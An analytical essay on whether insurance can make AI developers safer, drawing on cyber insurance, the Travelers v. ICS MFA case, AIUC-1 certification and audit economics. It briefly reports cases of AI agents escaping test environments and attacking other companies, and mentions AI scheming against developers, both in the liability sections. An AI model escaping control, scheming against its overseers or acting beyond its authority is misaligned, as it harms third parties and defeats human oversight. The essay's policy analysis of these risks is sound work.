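Trout argues that insurers are less prone to overconfidence about disasters because estimating risk is their business and regulators test whether they could survive a very bad year. EU rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough capital for a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year. But Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model of financially distressed companies Trout uses, doubt that insurance would help such companies much. Trout disagrees, partly because their model leaves out everything an insurer can do besides adjusting the premium.

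Trout also concedes that premiums alone would do little to counter competitive pressure. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn an AI company an extra $50 million but add $2 million to the damages it expects to pay. A perfectly calculated premium would rise by about $2 million, the same cost the company faced without insurance, so the company would still release the model early. To change that decision, the insurer would have to do more than charge a fair price, such as refuse to cover a model that hadn't finished safety testing.

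### What makes an insurer try hard

Even when a company is far too careless, its insurer may do little about it. Trout identifies four things that affect how hard insurers try and how well they succeed: the policyholder, the risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the insurance market.

Insurers put more effort into large business customers than into households. Inspecting every home costs too much, and most people couldn't answer detailed questions about the safety of the products they own, whereas a manufacturer has engineers and records to draw on. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million, which makes sense because one claim on such a policy could badly hurt an insurer's results for the year.

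Some risks are harder for insurers to reduce than others. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, too late for higher premiums to change what their employers did. Insurers also struggle when the technology or the law changes quickly, because they can't tell which precautions will still be worth paying for. Criminals respond to insurance too. A kidnapper may demand more if he thinks an insurer will pay.

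Trout finds that specialised insurers do better than general ones, and that mutuals do especially well. A mutual is owned by its policyholders, so they keep the savings when it prevents a loss. They may also know one another's businesses well enough to notice who is being careless. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry but isn't a mutual, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to what the inspectors find. Trout says that nearly all the prominent success stories involve mutuals, although companies willing to form a mutual may already have been more careful than most.

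A monopoly insurer has more reason to make its customers safer because no rival can take them afterward, and Trout cites evidence that monopolists invest more in preventing losses. But a monopoly could backfire where companies are liable only for negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry would want every customer to meet the existing standard but might oppose a higher one. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its competitors.

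### Bad advice and escaped models

Trout's framework leads to very different answers for two accidents an AI developer might cause. In the first, a customer follows a chatbot's faulty advice and loses a few hundred dollars. In the second, which is Trout's example, a model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes.

Customers already punish developers for product faults such as bad advice. If a chatbot keeps making expensive mistakes, some users will complain, switch to a competitor or refuse to pay as much. The developer sees these mistakes often enough to learn from them, and its executives can hardly convince themselves that they never happen. It therefore has strong reasons to fix the chatbot even without insurance, which leaves less for an insurer to improve. The insurer also has little reason to investigate each small claim. It can offer a low coverage limit, wait for claims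 and adjust the premium later.

This argument is weaker when customers can't tell which products are safe. Trout accepts that an insurer could then help by checking products and vouching for the safe ones. Many businesses that buy AI agents probably can't tell, so insurance could still be useful for ordinary AI products even if it does less to prevent catastrophes.

An escaped model mainly harms people who never bought anything from the developer. They can't punish it by switching to a competitor, so the threat of a lawsuit has to provide most of its incentive to be careful. A developer that has never had such an accident may underestimate the probability of one, and a race with competitors gives it another reason to spend less on safety. Trout finds little evidence that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof, but he thinks these other problems lead them to take much less care than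 is ideal.

An insurer that covered five AI developers for $500 million each couldn't wait for a few losses and then correct its prices. It would have to study how a model could escape before selling the policies. With only five customers, it could send engineers to each one.

Research on pollution insurance offers some evidence that insurance can make policyholders more careful. According to Trout, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful and at best helped slightly, but insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. He also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies that could escape their debts through bankruptcy as evidence that requiring insurance can improve outcomes.

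But a storage tank is much easier to insure than a frontier AI model, because there are many similar tanks, insurers can inspect them, and engineers understand why they leak. A leak also usually costs far less than the $100 million Trout uses to define a catastrophe. He relies mainly on economic theory, doesn't try to estimate the size of the benefits, and says his framework needs more testing against real cases.

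Insurers may also refuse to cover the risks where Trout thinks they could do the most good. Nuclear power plants could not get insurance in the industry's early days, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the September 11 attacks. The government had to intervene in both cases, and Trout thinks it would also have to require catastrophe cover for AI developers. He finds that insurers have been fairly good at pricing dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, but very bad at pricing those they hadn't thought of. For example, few had planned for the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

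The best evidence that insurers reduce harm comes from workplaces and cars, where they can count injuries or monitor how people drive. For catastrophes caused by AI, insurers would have no long claims history and no obvious warning sign to track, as car insurers track hard braking. They would have to judge developers by their precautions, with very little evidence about which ones work.

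## What happened when cyber insurers required security controls?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, because insurers had few past claims to learn from and had to price a technology that kept changing. By 2022, most cyber insurers also had a requirement close to what AI safety advocates now propose. They required multi-factor authentication (MFA), where anyone logging in must give a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone (Insurance Journal, 2022).

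### Cheap cover, then ransomware

The cyber insurance market grew out of lawsuits over stolen data. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information, and people who learned that their data had leaked began to sue. Insurers then offered to pay for the lawsuits, as Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). They cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people.

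The US government hoped that insurers would also prevent breaches. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts in Washington on how to expand the cyber insurance market. The idea was that insurers would study their claims, learn which security tools stopped attacks, and charge less to companies that used them. They could also update their demands every year when policies were renewed, whereas a new regulation could take many years to pass.

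Instead, insurers sent applicants long questionnaires and mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. Shostack + Friends' *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post on a security practitioner's blog, argues that insurers had little idea what led to serious incidents and repeatedly charged the wrong price, often draining their reserves. (The post also predicts that no AI insurance customer will ever see a payout. That seems unlikely, since cyber insurers have paid out billions.)

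Insurance claims for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them, jumped in 2019 and 2020. Insurers hadn't anticipated the increase. They doubled or tripled premiums for many customers, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a newsletter on cyber threats for healthcare organisations, reports that insurers also imposed strict conditions on applicants and that some left the market.

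Cyber insurance prices then fell again. The broker Marsh publishes a quarterly index of what businesses pay for insurance compared with a year earlier. Its cyber figures for the first half of 2026 appear in a Polish report, *Ceny ubezpieczeń na świecie spadły o 6% w drugim kwartale 2026 roku*, and those for the third quarter in ECO's *Preços dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre* (2026). The loss figures below come from Weiss's article for actuaries, *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* They are rough because Weiss took them from an insurance website.

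| Period | Insured ransomware losses | Cyber insurance prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $500 million | About to rise sharply |
| After the 2019–20 claims | – | Doubled or tripled for many customers |
| Third quarter of 2023 | – | Began to fall |
| 2025 | $4 billion to $6 billion | Still falling |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | Down 5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | Down 5% (2% in the US) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | – | Down 4% |

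The recent cuts are small compared with the earlier increases. Three years of 5% cuts would take about 14% off a premium, so a customer whose premium had doubled would still pay about 70% more than before the ransomware wave.

The fall in cyber insurance prices doesn't show that MFA and other controls worked. Marsh attributes the fall in business insurance prices generally to insurers having plenty of capital, cheaper reinsurance and strong competition. Property insurance prices fell by 10% in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as cyber prices, even though MFA doesn't prevent property losses such as storm damage. Ransomware losses don't show whether the controls worked either. They were around ten times higher in 2025 than in 2019, but insurers may have had many more customers by then, and attackers may have become more active.

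Competition can also weaken the other incentives insurers give policyholders. ECO reports that businesses renewing their policies in the third quarter negotiated higher limits and lower deductibles, so they will bear less of their next loss. The figures cover all business insurance, not just cyber.

Cyber insurance prices may soon start to rise again. Snape (2026) reports in *Cyber rates keep falling* that US cyber insurers are paying out a growing share of their premiums in claims, which suggests that prices are close to their lowest point. AI could add to those claims. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Weiss notes that security experts disagree about how new this ability is, but suggests that actuaries reconsider how often they expect attacks.

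### International Control Services

Insurers usually ask about security controls on the application form. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application questions* lists multi-factor authentication, regular backups, software updates, email filtering, encryption and limits on administrators' access among the controls they ask about. Many insurers now also want endpoint detection, software on each laptop and server that watches for signs of an attack. A company that can restore its own files from backups has less reason to pay a ransom, but it can rely on those backups only if it has tested them.

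In an Illinois lawsuit, the insurer Travelers sought to get out of a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer. It alleged that ICS had misrepresented its use of multifactor authentication (MFA) on the application form. ICS had suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020 after hackers obtained an administrator's username and password. When it applied for the policy, it told Travelers about the attack and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

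In March 2022 the president of ICS signed the application and a separate form about MFA. Travelers later alleged that ICS stated in these forms that it required MFA for email, remote access to its network, and access to its servers and other equipment. Travelers sold ICS a policy with a $1 million limit, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). The policy took effect on April 4.

In May, attackers got into an ICS server and carried out another ransomware attack. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used MFA only on its firewall, which controls traffic between a company's network and the internet. On July 6, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. It said it would not have sold the policy if it had known the truth.

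ICS settled on August 26, agreeing with the insurer that the policy was void from the start and covered no past, present or future claims. Each company paid its own legal costs. Because they settled, the court never decided whether ICS's answers were false or whether MFA on the server would have stopped the attack.

Travelers might not have needed to show that MFA would have made a difference. Lockton, an insurance broker, explains that US law generally lets an insurer rescind a policy over a false answer that mattered to the risk it accepted, even if the customer made an honest mistake and the answer had no bearing on the claim. A company that wrongly says it encrypts its data could therefore lose its cover after an attack that had nothing to do with encryption, if the insurer would have rejected an accurate application.

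Rescinding the policy saved Travelers from paying the claim but did not prevent the attack. Travelers had accepted a signed form from ICS, whose systems hackers had already entered with an administrator's password. If someone had checked the server in March, ICS could have added MFA before the policy started.

The case may still have made other companies more careful. Lockton has seen insurers challenge wrong answers more often, and it warns its clients to describe their controls accurately. A company that reads the warning might check its servers and find the same gap, or it might instead just ask a lawyer to word its answers more cautiously.

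### Scans, conditions and prices

Insurers can check some answers without relying on the customer. Trout reports that cyber insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses. Carrier Management wrote in June 2026 that they were moving towards active surveillance because AI has shortened the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its use in an attack. If a serious flaw appears in a common program in July, an insurer can use a scan to find the customers still running it that week. An insurer using an annual questionnaire might not ask about it until the following spring.

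A scan from outside a company's network can find an out-of-date server that faces the internet, but it usually can't detect whether an employee needs a second code to log in to a server inside the network. ICS did have MFA on its firewall, so its defences might have looked adequate from outside. Trout says some insurers now work with cloud providers, which already hold much of the information an insurer needs about a customer's systems.

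Once an insurer knows about a control, it can make the control a condition of cover or charge less to customers who have it. Cyber insurers have mostly required controls rather than offered discounts for them. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes require multi-factor authentication, but say most still set premiums by revenue and industry.

Suppose two manufacturers each have $40 million in revenue and use MFA, but only one practises restoring its backups every month. Under this kind of pricing, both pay the same premium. A company without MFA has a strong reason to install it, since it may not get a policy otherwise. But a company that already meets the minimum gains nothing from its insurer by doing more.

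### What claims data can prove

Insurers have application forms from many customers, so they can compare the answers with later claims to identify which customers are likely to be cheap to insure. It is much harder to show that a control prevented attacks, and harder still to show that insurance was responsible for preventing them.

Companies with MFA may make fewer claims than others even if MFA does nothing, because they may also be more likely to have a security team. Suppose 1% of companies with a team make a claim each year, compared with 5% of those without one, whether or not they use MFA. If 90% of MFA users have a team but only 20% of other companies do, 1.4% of MFA users will make a claim each year, compared with 4.2% of other companies. An insurer that compared only those two rates could wrongly conclude that MFA prevents two thirds of attacks.

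The insurer could still use multi-factor authentication (MFA) to choose its customers, because companies with MFA would make fewer claims. But making everyone else install MFA would reduce claims less than the insurer hoped, since the companies without a security team would still not have one.

Wrong answers can also distort comparisons based on application forms. Such a comparison would count ICS as a company that used MFA and still suffered a ransomware attack. Enough cases like this would make MFA look less effective than it is.

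Schwarcz and Wolff mention a statistic about AI that is easy to misread for a similar reason. In a 2025 IBM study, 13% of the companies surveyed had experienced a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of the breached companies had no access controls on their AI systems. The 97% figure is evidence for access controls only if companies without a breach were less likely to lack them. If 97% of those companies also lacked access controls, an underwriter could not use the figure to predict which companies will be breached next.

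Insurers' claims files often lack information about which safeguards a company had in place when it was attacked. After an attack, an insurer may supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that some of these lawyers don't want anyone to record that information. A written record that a company had switched off MFA could help the insurer learn what went wrong, but it could also help people suing the company, and the lawyer's job is to limit the damages. Trout, who is more optimistic about insurance, agrees that this happens and says that insurers' lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

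Even if multi-factor authentication (MFA) works, insurers may not be the reason companies adopted it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says MFA became standard because insurers grew nervous about cyber risk in the 2010s. But JD Supra links the spread of insurers' MFA requirements to the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which shut the largest US oil pipeline for several days. Many executives who read about the shutdown would have wanted better security even if their insurer hadn't required it.

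Comparing customers by renewal date would be a better test. If an insurer started requiring MFA on January 1, customers that renewed in January would face the requirement almost a year before those that had renewed in December. The two groups should otherwise be similar. If the January group then adopted MFA faster and suffered fewer attacks, the requirement would be the most likely explanation.

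Insurers' profits are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that its loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, is well controlled. But an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $80 million in claims can cut its loss ratio from 80% to 40% by doubling its prices, even if it prevents no attacks.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on insurance

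Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from this record that liability law and insurance will do little to make many AI systems safer. They expect AI insurers to struggle, as cyber insurers did, with data, assessing customers, choosing safeguards, and catastrophic losses.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies had no legal duty to report most attacks and often kept them quiet to protect their reputation. Attackers also changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents either, and sometimes nobody can tell that AI was involved, such as when a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware.

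Trout replies that every new risk starts without data and that AI is easier to test than most new risks. An insurer can pay people to attack an AI agent and count how often it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. He also expects less trouble from adaptive opponents, except where AI systems scheme against their developers. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and attacked other companies make that exception harder to dismiss.

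Testing works well for a customer service agent, which an insurer can try on thousands of typical requests. The insurer must still estimate how much each failure would cost, and the test results go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues warn that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, which is too fast for conventional models based on past claims.

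Schwarcz and Wolff's strongest point is that insurers struggle to assess their customers. A company can truthfully say it uses encryption or MFA even if it set them up badly or missed some old accounts. Insurers could send experts to inspect, but customers and brokers dislike intrusive checks and can take their business elsewhere. AI systems are at least as complicated, and most insurers have few people who understand them. Underwriters may already be too trusting. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents.

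Trout replies that continuous scanning is starting to solve this problem. CSIS is less convinced, saying that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure to verify controls. Both could be partly right, since scanning is recent and doesn't cover everything. But an AI insurer that waits for the technology to improve, as cyber insurers did, will spend years relying on what applicants report on their forms.

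Schwarcz and Wolff's third objection is that insurers never found out which safeguards work best. They required common ones, such as encryption and firewalls, but often lacked good evidence about how much each helped. Trout replies that insurers now agree on requiring MFA and endpoint detection, which shows that lasting precautions exist even when attackers keep adapting. That reasonably answers the claim that insurers can't settle on anything, but it doesn't show that they chose the best controls, since an industry can agree on a requirement without measuring its effect.

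The fourth problem is catastrophes. A flaw in Windows or a failure at Amazon's cloud business could hit customers in every country and industry at once. Cyber insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some of the worst cases, such as attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because most AI products depend on a few companies' models. To address this, Trout proposes a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies.

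In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Catherine Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham predict that worries about the availability of AI insurance will prove exaggerated. They note that cyber insurance also started with small amounts of cover, and put the US market at $16.5 billion today. They may well be right that AI insurance will grow in the same way. But Schwarcz and Wolff complain that cyber insurance did little to improve security as it grew.

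Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge exceptions to their argument. Insurers may do well with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and there may be enough of them to build reliable models. Narrow performance guarantees like Munich Re's are another exception. Schwarcz and Wolff are mainly concerned with chatbots, AI agents and possible catastrophes, where insurers see fewer incidents and know less about what would prevent them.

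They would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests than wait for insurers. In 2022, 20 years after California's breach law, the United States passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. If Congress had passed it earlier, insurers would probably know much more about which controls work. Trout also wants more transparency, but disagrees with them about how much insurance could achieve afterwards.

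### From MFA to AI safeguards

MFA was an easy control to require because security engineers already knew about it, most companies could afford it, and anyone with access to a server could check whether it was switched on. Even so, Travelers sold ICS a policy without finding out that ICS's server lacked MFA.

Some safeguards for AI agents are similar, such as limits on which records an agent can open or a rule that a person must approve large payments. Insurers can see without decades of claims that an agent with no access to a bank account can't withdraw money from it. They could require these restrictions now, as they did with MFA.

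It is much less clear what an insurer should require of a company training a frontier model. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on how to make many AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. If an insurer asked applicants whether they red-team their models, every large developer could truthfully answer yes, even though one might have spent a weekend on it and another six months. Even the longer test might miss the behaviour that later causes a disaster.

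## How do insurers tie AI coverage to safety standards and audits?

An insurer would learn more by asking whether a company's AI agent had passed a particular set of tests, run by an outside party in the last three months, than whether the company does any red-teaming. AIUC, the startup that certified ElevenLabs, has built its business around such tests. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and arranges insurance for companies that meet the standard. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified.

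### What AIUC-1 requires

The July 2026 text of the standard has 51 requirements in six domains. It appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority |
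| Safety | 12 | Test the system before releasing it |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement breaks down into controls, the specific measures an auditor looks for. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide on ElevenLabs' website, Limebear counts 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. The controls that apply depend on what the agent does, so a voice agent faces different checks from one that writes code.

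AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. An auditor would check how the company restricts the agent to approved tools, what limits it puts on transactions, and whether it records each action. A tester would then try to get the agent to do things it shouldn't. The company could also have a person approve sensitive actions, but that control is optional.

A company can also leave out the human oversight requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review, monitor the agent for known risks, and give users a way to stop it. This may be reasonable, since a human check on every call would defeat the purpose of many voice agents. But an underwriter who saw only the certificate wouldn't know whether a person approves a $10,000 refund.

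A company can meet some mandatory requirements with paperwork. According to myctrl.tools' *Establish input data policy*, which reproduces part of the standard, every company needs a policy on how it uses customers' data, and typically proves it by showing its terms of service or privacy policy. For the copyright requirement, AIUC says that protections from the developer of the underlying model may serve as the main safeguard. One of its examples is a clause in which the developer agrees to pay for infringement claims, which could save the insurer a lot of money without reducing how much the agent copies.

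Six requirements are harder to satisfy with documents because they call for outside testing at least every three months. Testers try to manipulate the agent, and they check for harmful answers, answers on subjects it should avoid, made-up facts, misuse of its tools, and any other serious risks the company has identified. The text in the filing doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so how much a pass shows about an agent's safety depends on the threshold AIUC applies.

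AIUC-1's two requirements on misuse come closest to the dangers people worry about with frontier developers. A company can meet them with the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That is sensible for a firm that sells an appointment-booking agent and couldn't run such tests itself, but it means AIUC-1 provides no independent check on the developer.

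### From the first audit to the next

Limebear describes four stages, which usually take four to eight weeks. AIUC and the company first work out which agents the audit will cover and which safeguards are missing. The company fixes the gaps, AIUC attacks the agent with simulated conversations, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter and a full audit every year.

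AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's material, according to its filing. Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue it, but AIUC is more likely to be right about its own procedure. AIUC also decides who can be an auditor. The compliance firm Schellman (2026) became the first in February, and Coalfire (2026) received provisional accreditation in May. Sensiba, which also has provisional status, says full accreditation follows once it completes a "witness audit". The standards company BSI also audits companies' policies and processes for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

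An AI agent can change a lot in three months. Suppose a retailer passes its test on March 1, then switches to a new model on March 2 and raises the agent's refund limit from $100 to $10,000. The certificate is still valid even though the tests were on a different system. AIUC-1 requires a named person to approve important changes and document the decision, but that person works for the retailer. In its filing, AIUC recommends that financial companies reassess an agent whenever its model, tools, permissions or transaction limits change. An insurer could write the same rule into a policy.

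### ElevenLabs and its policy

ElevenLabs says in its announcement of the policy that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The number of failures would be more useful. Limebear says the process produces pass and fail rates for each category, but neither the guide nor the announcement gives them for ElevenLabs.

The policy followed in February 2026. It covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. The announcement and Limebear's guide omit most details a buyer would want to compare.

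| Term | What the announcement and guide disclose |
|---|---|
| Losses covered | Mistakes such as giving a customer incorrect information |
| Insurers | "Leading insurers", without names |
| Limit | Nothing for this policy |
| Premium and deductible | Nothing |
| Exclusions | Nothing |
| Discount for certification | Nothing |
| Effect of failing a later test | Nothing |

AIUC is a managing general agent, so other insurers carry the risk on the policies it sells. According to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC and Schellman, the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London. Insurers sometimes make this kind of backing public. Atrium has announced that it, QBE and Apollo back the AI policies sold by Testudo, with limits of up to $9.25 million per customer.

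It is also unclear how far the tests apply to the agents people actually talk to. Other businesses have built more than three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform. Limebear says these businesses start with up to 75% of the certification requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests.

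The remaining 25% could matter most, because each business decides what its agent knows and can do. A clinic might give its agent access to medical records, while a cinema's agent only reads out film times. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that testing a foundation model can't establish whether a particular deployment has proper controls. The same reasoning applies to testing a voice platform, so an insurer covering the clinic should want tests of the clinic's own agent.

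### No published discount

Neither the ElevenLabs announcement, Limebear's guide, nor AIUC's filing gives a premium difference for certified companies. Private quotes could include a discount, but these documents don't show how large it would be or how it would be calculated.

Insurers may have no discount to publish. Kvist says in the announcement that insurers offer AI-specific cover "to those who earn" the certificate. If an insurer only covers certified agents, it has no higher price for uncertified ones. Armilla AI says each of its policies includes independent certification of the customer's AI system. In both cases, the company's reward is being able to get a policy.

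This kind of reward can still be powerful, but like cyber insurers' MFA requirements, it gives a company that already meets the standard no reason to improve further. To encourage further improvement, the insurer would have to offer more, such as a lower premium or a higher limit.

### What an underwriter can do with a certificate

The simplest way for insurers to use a safety standard is as a minimum condition for coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, recommends that underwriters look at which standards an applicant has been audited against and use the audit report to speed up their own work. It also suggests that reinsurers, which insure insurers, encourage them to recognise certain standards and possibly to refuse companies that don't meet them. Reinsurers have a lot of influence because an insurer that can't pass on part of its risk will sell less cover.

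Minimum conditions are easy to administer because an underwriter with 300 applications can reject the uncertified ones without hiring anyone who understands prompt injection. But the underwriter may then stop asking questions, which is risky because the certificate covers particular agents. A company could certify its harmless scheduling agent and leave the one that moves money unaudited.

The second use is to set the price. Suppose a small software company has a 4% chance each year of a $1 million claim. With a 30% loading, its premium is $52,000. If certified companies have only a 2% chance, the insurer could charge them $26,000. But if the audit and quarterly tests cost $60,000 a year, the discount wouldn't cover them. The company would need another reason to get certified, such as a large customer that insists on it.

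The insurer would also need to know that certified companies have half as many claims. There are too few claims so far to tell, so Trout and colleagues suggest using an agent's test scores instead, though this has its own difficulties.

A certificate can also help the software company defend itself in court. Suppose a patient sues because the company's agent gave dangerous advice. In a negligence case, the patient has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The company could reply that it ran the tests experts recommend, fixed the problems that turned up and kept logs of the conversation. If the court agrees that this was reasonable care, the insurer pays only the legal costs.

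A company that follows industry practice can still lose in court. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm that the crews would have heard about on a working radio, even though tugboat companies didn't generally supply radios. A court could likewise decide that an AI standard was too weak. The audit report could also hurt the company's case if it listed a weakness that nobody fixed.

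Trout and colleagues treat limiting legal risk and reducing harm as separate purposes of a standard. An insurer can profit from either. They also want governments to recognise effective private standards in official guidance or purchasing rules. This recognition would probably give a certificate more weight in court.

Many of the paper's 37 authors have a commercial interest in these recommendations. Four work for AIUC, which would gain if insurers started requiring AIUC-1. Four more work for QBE, which helps back Testudo's AI policies. Others work for insurance brokers, a company that sells risk models, and an institute that promotes AI audits. The list also includes academics. According to the paper, only its lead author, Cristian Trout of AIUC, necessarily endorses all of its claims.

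### When the certifier also sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, discusses this arrangement in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings turned out to be inflated. He also notes that the company seeking the certificate chooses its own auditor and decides which agent to certify.

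ElevenLabs is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1 and helps shape its requirements for voice agents. AIUC has good reason to consult ElevenLabs, which knows far more about voice agents than most insurers do. But ElevenLabs is helping to write rules that auditors then apply to its own product.

A more distant conflict involves AIUC's investors, who include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Gallin, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*). AIUC-1 relies on model developers' own tests, including Anthropic's, for the most dangerous kinds of misuse.

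In its filing, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace a financial company's own judgment. It also warns that relying on a few testers or methods can lead to "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests overlook a weakness, hundreds of certified agents could share it, and the insurers covering them could face hundreds of claims at once.

Trout and colleagues recommend that advisory bodies write the standards and accredit the auditors, and that insurers use the results. AIUC currently does the jobs of both the advisory bodies and the insurers. Zeltser reports the founders' reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, didn't have to pay when bonds they had rated highly defaulted.

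This is a good reply if AIUC bears a meaningful share of the losses. Managing general agents usually earn a commission on each policy, and the insurers behind them pay the claims. Suppose one of these agents certifies 20 careless companies it should have rejected. Each pays a $50,000 premium and has expected claims of $100,000 a year. With a 20% commission, the agent earns $200,000. The insurers keep $800,000 in premiums and expect to pay $2 million in claims, so they expect to lose $1.2 million.

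If the agent had to pay 10% of the claims, its expected share would be $200,000, which would wipe out its commission. If it had to pay 20%, it would expect to lose $200,000 after commission, and it would have a strong reason to reject the careless companies. Neither AIUC's filing nor the ElevenLabs announcement states what share, if any, AIUC would pay. Knowing that share would tell us more about AIUC's incentives than a general statement about having "skin in the game", the phrase Zeno.FM uses.

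Even an insurance agent that pays no claims has reasons to keep them low. The insurers can inspect its work, offer it worse terms or stop backing it, and many such contracts pay a bonus when claims are low. But the agent earns its commission this year, while a lawsuit over bad AI advice might take three years to settle. A startup that needs to show its investors rapid growth may care more about this year's commission than about later claims.

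Low coverage limits weaken an insurer's incentive to pay for safety tests. Suppose an extra test costs $150,000 and reduces the yearly chance of a $200 million accident from 2% to 1%, preventing $2 million of expected harm. But if the policy's limit is $10 million, the insurer saves only $100,000 in expected claims, so it would skip the test even if it bore the entire insured loss.

Competition could push standards down further. Zeltser says auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on how companies protect data. Zeno.FM argues that nobody can turn AIUC-1 into an easy commodity, because an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or doesn't. Such testing makes it harder for a lenient auditor to pass a bad agent, but a rival could still sell an easier test, and AIUC could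 lower its own threshold to compete.

### Why insurers may audit too little

An honest insurer that pays every claim could still audit too little, because others benefit from its audits without paying for them. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, September 2026), a theoretical paper, analyses this problem for professionals who use AI. Bauer works for a compliance company.

A hospital might have to choose between two radiology groups that use the same AI system to write their reports. The radiologists in one group have kept up their skills and catch most of the AI's mistakes, while those in the other have stopped practising and miss many. The reports look equally good, so the hospital can't tell which group to hire. The skilled group could promise to pay a large sum for any mistake it misses. This promise would cost it less than it would cost the other group, because it would rarely have to pay.

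The promise is credible only if there is money to back it, and insurance can provide some of that money. If the insurer never checks the radiologists' skills, it charges both groups the same premium for the part it covers. Both groups can then afford that part equally well, so the hospital learns nothing about their skills from it.

In Bauer's model, the range of jobs for which the promise lets clients tell the groups apart is proportional to:

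provider's own capital + (1 + loading) × audit precision × insurer's capital

Audit precision is the probability that an audit reveals the group's true skill. Suppose the group has $1 million of its own capital, the insurer provides $10 million, and the loading is 30%. Without audits, the total is $1 million, and it would stay there even if the insurer provided $100 million. If audits reveal the group's skill half the time, the total with the insurer's $10 million rises to $7.5 million.

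The hospital benefits when it can tell the groups apart, but it isn't the insurer's customer and pays nothing for the audit. The insurer therefore has a reason to spend less on audits than would be best for everyone. However, the promise needs only a limited amount of auditing. If the results leak to clients and the audits are good enough, clients can rely on the results directly, which makes the promise redundant.

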